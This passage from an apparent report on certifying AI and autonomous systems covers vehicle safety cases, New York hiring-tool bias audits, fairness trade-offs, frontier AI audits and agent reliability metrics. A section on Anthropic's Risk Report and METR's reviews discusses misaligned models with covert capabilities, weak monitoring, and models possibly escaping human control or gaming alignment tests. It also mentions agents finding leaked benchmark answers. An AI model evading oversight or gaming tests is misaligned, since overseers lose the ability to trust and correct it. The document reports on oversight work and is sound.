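Neither rule covers how to judge a trained model, and the industry has written separate documents for that. The older car standards deal with broken parts (ISO 26262) and with functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that low sun can dazzle (ISO 21448). ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on setting safety requirements for a model, managing its data and arguing that its remaining errors are tolerable. It is voluntary and preliminary. A document of this type can last at most six years before ISO must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it.

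UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It is built around the safety case. A company following it must state its claims, explain its reasoning, supply evidence and let an independent assessor challenge all of it. The standard does not set a minimum level of driving safety.

A small part of a safety case for a driverless taxi on freeways might look like this:

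| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays out of closed lanes | 2,000 test approaches to closures marked with cones and signs | Police close a road with nothing but a parked car |
| If it cannot tell whether a lane is open, it stops in a safe place | Tests with covered or contradictory signs | The car is wrong but confident, so it never hesitates |
| The company notices mistakes quickly | A count of entries into closed lanes, with a limit that ends freeway service | Nobody reports an entry that causes no crash |

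The assessor's work matters most in the last column. The claim can be false even if all 2,000 tests are genuine, because the argument depends on real closures resembling those in the tests. UL 4600 helps by providing long lists of hazards and situations for the company to consider. It also calls for indicators that keep testing each claim after launch.

A safety case can fail badly if the people preparing it already believe the system is safe. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, and they had treated the case largely as paperwork. A company whose cars have driven many millions of miles faces the same temptation.

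### Counting miles

Why not just count deaths? Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how many miles this would take. Americans then suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had exactly this rate, and deaths occurred independently, the probability of none in *n* miles would be e^(−0.0000000109 × *n*). For 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as the average, this probability must be no more than 5%:

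*n* ≥ ln 20 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet safer than human drivers could still fail the test of covering that distance without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

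Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven the distance in Kalra and Paddock's argument, which at the time seemed to show that road testing could never be enough. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

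The total is close to 275 million miles, but it does not settle how Waymo's death rate compares with the national average. The calculation requires that there be no deaths, regardless of fault, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. The national average also includes country roads, where Waymo rarely drives. The miles were driven by many versions of the software, so the current version has driven only some of them.

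The injury figure is much stronger because injuries are common. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 270 million miles would produce about 208 injuries. An 82% reduction would leave 37, and that difference is too large to be due to chance. These are not Waymo's actual numbers, because Waymo counts crashes and compares its crash rate with that of drivers in similar places. Doubts remain about the comparison, which the company made itself, and about differences that an average can hide. The public could not ride on freeways until November 2025, so most of these miles must come from city streets.

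On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

These incidents don't count as injury crashes, so the 82% would be the same without them, yet a car that drives into a work zone at speed could kill several people at once. Waymo's statistics remain good evidence about ordinary city driving, but a regulator needs separate evidence about rare, dangerous situations, which the claims in a safety case are meant to address. A count of entries into closed lanes would have shown the fault before anyone was hurt, if somebody was keeping one and had set a limit.

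### The three fields compared

| | Medical devices | Aircraft | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Clinical results for the stated purpose; in the United States, often equivalence to an older device | Records of requirements, data, training and tests, with more checking for more severe failures | Safety documents, track and road tests, and crash records |
| Assessor | A notified body in the EU; the FDA in the United States | An aviation authority such as EASA or the FAA | A national authority under the UN rules; in the United States the manufacturer, with state permits for driverless cars |
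| Treatment of change | A new review for significant changes, unless the regulator accepted them in advance | No learning in service; every new version is a controlled change | Under the UN rules, an audited update process and a new look at changes that affect the approval; in the United States, updates at the manufacturer's own responsibility, with recalls and permit limits if they go wrong |

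## Hiring tools and general-purpose models: audits without an established product test

It is much harder to show that a hiring program wrongly rejected an applicant than that a medical device misread a retina. A specialist can check the device's reading against better images, but nobody sees how the rejected applicant would have done the job. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task to test. Auditors still assess both kinds of system. In New York, they calculate ratios that the city prescribes for hiring tools. For general-purpose models, they mostly examine the developer's safety practices and its arguments that the risks are low.

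### New York's yearly bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from screening applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

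The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Dividing this by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 24 of 80 in another. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the second group's impact ratio is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

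Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. A ratio of 0.75 would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove discrimination. Two more selections in the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.81, and a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap this wide by chance about one time in six. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

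Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 may keep using it under this law after publishing the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Ratios for small groups can also be unstable. In the city's worked example, an imaginary tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such unstable figures but leaves the smallest groups unchecked.

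Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but this comparison can hide a large disadvantage. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from the first group, the second group's impact ratio for interviews is 4/16 = 0.25.

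### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to half an hour per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

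The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including people's. So one employer may need an audit while another using the same software does not, and each decides for itself whether it needs one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Their sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

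Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private. The researchers calculated a maximum fine of $547,500 for ignoring the law for a year, and a discrimination case that relied on a published ratio could cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

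A larger collection of audits had less favourable results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about four in ten full audits would have at least one ratio that low.

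Missing data make all these figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose 20 such people also applied in the example where 24 of 80 were selected. If all 20 belonged to the second group, its selection rate could range from 24/100 to 44/100, and its impact ratio from 0.60 to 1.10. With this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the people with missing data have the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure falls to 28%.

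The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

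The 17 problems are only potential violations, and they concern companies that had published something. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but it refused to look for violations proactively, to find out why it receives so few complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI, a consultancy that conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

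A public register of audits would probably be the most useful fix. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. If employers also had to list the tools they consider exempt and explain why, outsiders could finally tell whether an employer has no tool that the law covers or is ignoring the law.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

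The impact ratio is based only on selections and doesn't measure whether the tool chose well, so a tool that picked applicants by lottery would get a ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had used a random-number generator to produce the scores they tested. An audit of random scores is likely to find little bias whatever the real tool does.

An auditor who also knew which applicants could do the job could check whether the tool makes mistakes equally often in each group. The auditor could also check whether the tool is calibrated, which here means that the applicants it recommends are equally likely to be suitable in each group, and that the same is true of the applicants it does not recommend. Both requirements seem reasonable, but a tool usually cannot meet both.

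Suppose 200 people apply from each of two groups, and half of group A but only 30% of group B are suitable. Two tools treat group A identically and differ in how they treat group B:

| | Group A, either tool | Group B, tool with equal error rates | Group B, tool with equal calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Applicants recommended | 100 | 68 | 50 |
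| Suitable people among them | 90 | 54 | 45 |
| Share of suitable people missed | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of unsuitable people recommended | 10% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Chance that a recommended person is suitable | 90% | 79% | 90% |
| Chance that a rejected person is suitable | 10% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

An employer using the first tool has some reason to trust a recommendation less if the applicant is from group B. The second tool is two and a half times as likely to fail to recommend a suitable applicant from group B as one from group A.

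Better engineering could shrink this conflict but not remove it. If *p* is the share of a group that is suitable, *m* the share of suitable people missed and *f* the share of unsuitable people recommended, the chance that a recommended person is suitable is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *m* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, this chance also differs, unless *f* is zero. If *f* is zero, the groups still differ in the same way among the people the tool rejects, unless *m* is also zero. So both demands can hold only if the groups have equal shares of suitable applicants or the tool makes no mistakes.

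Neither tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the first tool would have to recommend 80 people from group B instead of 68. Only six suitable people are left to add, so at least six of the twelve additional people would be unsuitable.

An auditor should also ask where the 30% came from. Employers usually judge suitability by how managers rated earlier staff. If managers underrated people from group B, the figure is too low, and a tool calibrated to it repeats their prejudice. Selection rates can be calculated without these ratings, which is a good reason for a city to start with them. Certifiers who claim more than a comparison of selection rates should choose their measure before testing and publish the results on the other measures too, so that a rejected applicant can see what the employer gave up on those.

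### Auditing the developer instead of the model

People use the same general-purpose model to write poems, summarise contracts and ask about medicine doses. For the fracture tool, an assessor could describe the patients, rate the harm of a missed fracture and derive a pass mark. For a general-purpose model, the assessor would have to repeat this for every use, and customers keep inventing new ones. An error rate of 1% might be excellent for summaries but terrible for doses. A single certificate for all uses would have no meaningful pass mark, but an assessor can certify a product that uses the model for one job.

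Some risks remain with the developer whatever the product is. A model that can help criminals break into computers may do so through many products. Other risks arise before a model has any customers, for example when a company's own staff let a new model work on its internal systems. Auditors assess both kinds of risk by examining how the developer tests and guards its models and decides whether to release them. They also check the developer's specific claims about risk.

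*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such audits. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information such as training records, model internals and staff interviews. They would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. For each risk, they would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

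The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditors do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company; speak mainly about particular systems | A starting point for all frontier AI; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
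| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A level describes the audit, not the company's safety, so auditors could complete an AAL-2 audit and conclude that the developer is careless. The levels are useful mainly because they make an audit's limits obvious. A reader who sees "AAL-1" rather than just "independently audited" knows that the auditors could not have ruled out serious deception.

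Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. This suits frequently updated models much better than a certificate with a fixed three-year term. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the demand for this work.

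### A developer's risk claims under review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what auditors have to work with. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is built like a safety case from eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the second is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A later claim is that the company would probably contain some kinds of harm before they became catastrophic.

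METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

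A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. Agreement based on the model's weak capabilities also soon becomes outdated, because each new model is more capable than the last.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not check the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

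METR had much more access for a second review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research too fast for people to control. METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other AI developers.

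Greater access therefore made METR's judgement better informed but harder for others to check. The right to disclose that material was redacted helps, since readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that someone could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Anthropic's numbered claims partly address the first problem, because a reviewer can say which claim lacks support, but they do not address the measurement problem. Assessors can count the fractures a tool misses, but they have no sample of typical takeover attempts from which to estimate a rate, so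 calling a takeover "very unlikely" remains a judgement.

### Assessors inside the companies, and the coming deadlines

Anthropic and OpenAI have since started to embed outside assessors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

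Assessors embedded in a company can watch a model during training and ask staff about decisions, which should reveal problems that a written report leaves out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, but acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Until there are standards, readers cannot easily compare an assessment of Anthropic with one of OpenAI. METR had earlier tried a common approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

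Illinois passed the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

At the federal level, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

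### Certificates for AI agents

A certificate offered with an AI agent may cover only the supplier's management, as the one for the bank's office agent did. AIUC-1, a commercial standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, is aimed more directly at agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and it combines a review of the supplier's controls with technical tests. The bank should ask for the test results as well as the certificate, to find out whether the tests involved invoices, how often the agent succeeded, and whether it succeeded again when the testers repeated a task.

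Agents also change faster than auditors can reassess them. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) reviewed thirteen audit frameworks and found that these rely on documents and lack the automation and continuous monitoring that agents need. They propose breaking each claim about a system into small checks that software can rerun, then combining the results into a current status for the system and the organisation. They demonstrated this by applying Australian AI guidelines to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their framework also reached "posture-ready" status on a benchmark they had designed themselves.

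With frequent checks, the bank would learn sooner that something had changed, but how much it learned about the agent's work would depend on what the checks measured. For example, an hourly check that logging is switched on would not detect that the agent had begun copying invoice totals into the wrong account.

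## Testing predictability: repeated runs, stated confidence and guaranteed error rates

A bank can live with an invoice agent that gets 5% of invoices wrong if it knows which 5% to check. If the errors could be anywhere, someone has to check every invoice and the agent saves little work. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance whether a system will be right. It raises three questions, and each needs its own test:

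- Does the agent produce the same result when someone runs it again on the same invoice?
- When it reports 90% confidence, is it right 90% of the time?
- Do its errors fall mostly in kinds of invoice that the bank can name beforehand?

### Running the same task again

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, the results can vary, for instance because rounding differs slightly with server load. An agent that handles an invoice correctly in a demonstration may therefore fail on the same invoice the next day.

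Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's consistency across repeated runs. The tester runs each task several times and records the share *p* of runs that succeed. The task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. If four runs out of five succeed, *p* is 0.8 and the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed and 1 if they all do.

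A task that a system fails every time also scores 1 for consistency, because (0 − 1)² = 1, so a high score doesn't show that the system performs well. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed only 20.5% of a set of airline customer-service tasks but scored 0.761 for consistency, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page reports that this newer model completed 60.3% of the tasks but scored almost the same for consistency, at 0.795.

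The score is still useful for comparing agents of equal accuracy. Suppose one agent always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, while another succeeds in 60% of its runs on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.04. The bank could give the first agent the six tasks it can do and keep the other four for its staff. It couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent, but it could at least run that agent twice and investigate any disagreement.

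*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the share of tasks that an agent solves in all *k* runs, so consistent failure gets no credit. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the agent solves about 33% of tasks (0.8⁵) in all five of five runs. An assessor should report this share next to the plain accuracy.

Testing an agent with only a few runs makes it look more consistent than it is. If the agent has probability *p* of succeeding at a task, its expected consistency score over *k* independent runs is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score is 0.20 over five runs and 0.05 over twenty. This matters little when comparing agents tested with the same number of runs, but it matters more when a certifier sets a pass mark for consistency.

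Anyone quoting these scores should also check which version of the paper they come from. The formula in the February 2026 preprint mistakenly gave a task 0 if its runs disagreed at all. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the final version corrects it. The range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, AI as Normal Technology's announcement of the preprint, is therefore too low.

### Whether stated confidence means anything

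Suppose the agent enters 100 invoices and reports its confidence in each entry:

| Reported confidence | Invoices | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 15 points |

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

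0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 15 = 11.5 points.

Real systems report many different values, so testers group them into bands, and the result depends somewhat on the bands they choose.

Discrimination is a separate property: how well the confidence figures distinguish successes from failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties usually counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In the table, 72 correct and 28 wrong entries make 2,016 pairs of one correct and one wrong entry. The correct entry has the higher confidence in 1,233 pairs and the two tie in 540, so the AUROC is (1,233 + 270) / 2,016 ≈ 0.75.

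A system can have a low calibration error and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If the agent reported its actual accuracy, 72%, as its confidence for every invoice, its calibration error would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the bank could not tell which entries to check. If it instead reported 99% for every correct entry and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, but its average confidence would be almost 27 points too high.

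The bank should much prefer the overconfident agent, because the bank could catch every error by checking everything the agent rates below 99%. It could also correct the agent's confidence figures by comparing them with past results. Correction can't help with an agent that always reports the same number, because that number doesn't show where errors are more likely.

Rabanser and colleagues summarise both properties in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). A lower score is better. The agent that always reports 72% scores 0.20 and the overconfident agent scores 0.27, even though the overconfident agent is far more useful to this bank. A certifier should therefore publish calibration error and AUROC separately.

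### Fifteen agents on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. Each model ran with software that let it use tools. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

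Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model had that setting. After each attempt, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also reworded the instructions and disturbed the tools to measure robustness. Before the final version, they blocked three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including copies on public websites.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, the Brier-based score and robustness, rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives averages over both sets of tasks, and these four agents show how loosely the measures go together:

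| Accuracy | Consistency | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 20 points | 0.54 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 7 points | 0.75 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 26 points | 0.64 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 64 points | 0.57 |

The agent in the top row is the most accurate of the fifteen, but its confidence is barely better than chance at identifying its mistakes. Across the study, newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

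The separate measures are better evidence than the overall reliability score. Robustness, which makes up a third of that score, was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so it had little room to rise. The Brier part also tends to rise with accuracy, since an agent that always reports high confidence scores better when it is right more often. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points.

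Most agents also looked better calibrated once the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. An assessor should therefore check a sample of the answer key before criticising a supplier's confidence figures.

The tracker does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so it does not show whether the same weaknesses persist in the models of late 2026. The closest evidence since then comes from a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. The best model in the original paper scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page now lists GPT-6 Astra first with 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

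That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the newer models are better at recognising their own errors. A model could score 44 by answering 72% of questions correctly and 28% incorrectly, or by answering 50% correctly and 6% incorrectly and declining the other 44%.

### Foreseeing failure from the kind of task

GAIA's tasks come in three levels of difficulty, from one or two steps at the lowest to six or more at the highest. All the models were less accurate on harder tasks, so the number of steps helps to forecast failure. Consistency did not change with difficulty in the same way for every model, and some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed every time. Calibration and discrimination were on average slightly worse on the hardest tasks, so the agents' confidence was least helpful on the tasks they were most likely to fail.

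A bank needs categories that its staff can recognise before the agent starts work. Suppose it receives 900 ordinary invoices, of which the agent gets 2% wrong, and 100 credit notes, of which it gets 40% wrong. The agent then makes 18 errors on invoices and 40 on credit notes, or 58 in total. If staff handle the credit notes themselves, they take on 10% of the documents and avoid 40 of the 58 errors. If the errors were spread evenly, handling 10% of the documents would avoid only about six.

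Overall calibration can hide this pattern. An agent that reported 94% confidence for every document would be almost perfectly calibrated overall, since it gets 94.2% of them right, but it would be 34 percentage points too confident about credit notes. An assessor should calculate the calibration error for each kind of document as well as overall.

To test whether failures are foreseeable, the assessor should have the supplier list the kinds of document and the error rate it expects for each in writing, then compare these forecasts with results on fresh cases. Like weights and pass marks, the categories must be set before the results are known, or the supplier could present chance failures as known weaknesses. Each kind of document also needs enough cases of its own, as each age group did in the fracture test.

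MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, shows how to write down such a forecast in its working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, every claim about an agent should define the domain in which it works, the actions it may take and the controls around it. In one example, an agent closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades but escalates any alert that involves a restricted security. The claim is false if the agent keeps working outside its domain. An assessor could test this for the invoice agent by mixing in credit notes and counting how many it hands to a person.

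### Sets of answers with a chosen error rate

Confidence figures come with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one, but for a set of possible answers rather than a single answer. Suppose the agent has to decide which account an invoice belongs to and gives each account a probability. The bank wants sets that contain the right account 90% of the time.

1. The assessor collects 99 past invoices that played no part in training and whose right account is known.
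2. For each invoice, the assessor calculates a score: 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right account. A high score means that the agent considered the right answer unlikely.
3. The assessor sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. With *n* cases and a tolerated error rate *α*, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Suppose the threshold is 0.85.
4. For each new invoice, the agent returns every account with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%. If it gives travel 60%, training 25% and office supplies 10%, it returns travel and training.

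The guarantee assumes that the new invoice comes from the same source as the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With 99 cases, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1%, and a lower one needs more cases.

Even a poor agent can satisfy the guarantee by returning most of the accounts every time, so the 90% means little unless the certifier also publishes the average size of the sets.

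The 90% is also only an average. If a tenth of the documents are credit notes, sets that contain the right account for 95% of ordinary invoices and 45% of credit notes reach 90% overall. Calibrating each kind of document separately fixes this. The guarantee also averages over all the calibration samples the assessor might have drawn. With a single sample of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three points, so an assessor who wants to certify the threshold set from that sample should test it on further cases.

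Many commercial models do not provide their probabilities. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, instead asks the model each question ten times and ranks the answers by how often they occur. The score is the rank of the first acceptable answer. If no acceptable answer occurs, the set of answers can include a flag that the right one may be missing.

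Mouzouni tried this on GPT-4.1 with a target of 90%. The method worked well on school mathematics, where the most frequent answer alone was right for 95.6% of the test questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the sets contained the right answer only 83.8% of the time, because for about 15% of the questions the model never produced it in 20 attempts. The guarantee still held, since the flag counts as a success in such cases. But the flag appeared on 89% of the questions, including every one on which all ten answers agreed, so a user would soon learn to ignore it.

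Taking the most frequent of 20 answers also did little to reduce errors on MMLU, lowering the error rate from 21.2% for a single answer to 20.0%. Most of the model's mistakes evidently recur, so a bank can't take ten identical answers as proof that the answer is correct.

Assessors can save work by having another model mark the calibration cases, but it may accept many wrong answers. When Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 mark MMLU answers without an answer key, it approved 86% of the wrong ones.

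### What breaks the guarantee

The calculation fails when new cases do not resemble the calibration cases. Mouzouni lists three common reasons: someone picked the calibration cases for their difficulty, the supplier updated the system afterwards, or an adversary chose the new cases after seeing the old ones. For the invoice agent, invoices with an unusual layout from a new company could make the calculation fail.

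The guarantee can fail even if the invoices and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small language models under twelve combinations of temperature and numerical precision. Operators often lower the precision, which means storing the model's numbers in fewer bits, to save memory. The researchers then ran the models at low temperature and low precision on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a target of 90%:

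| Settings used for calibration | Sets containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| The same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different, average | 63.9% |
| Different, worst combination for each model | 50.8% |

A likely reason is that a low temperature makes probabilities more extreme. The probability of a correct answer ranked second may then drop close to zero and fall below a threshold that the assessor set at a higher temperature.

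The size of the damage is hard to predict. On a set of phone commands, average results stayed within a few points of the target. In a text-classification test, the worst mismatches left one model at 22% and another at 89%. Calibrating under every setting and using the most cautious threshold restored the target in nearly all cases, but made the sets larger. An assessor should therefore either fix the settings in the certificate or accept the larger sets needed to cover every setting the supplier may use.

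### What a certificate can claim

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. Hsu and colleagues add minimum values, a period of validity and a list of changes that void the claim. For an imaginary invoice agent, claims that meet these demands might look like this:

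| Question | Possible claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
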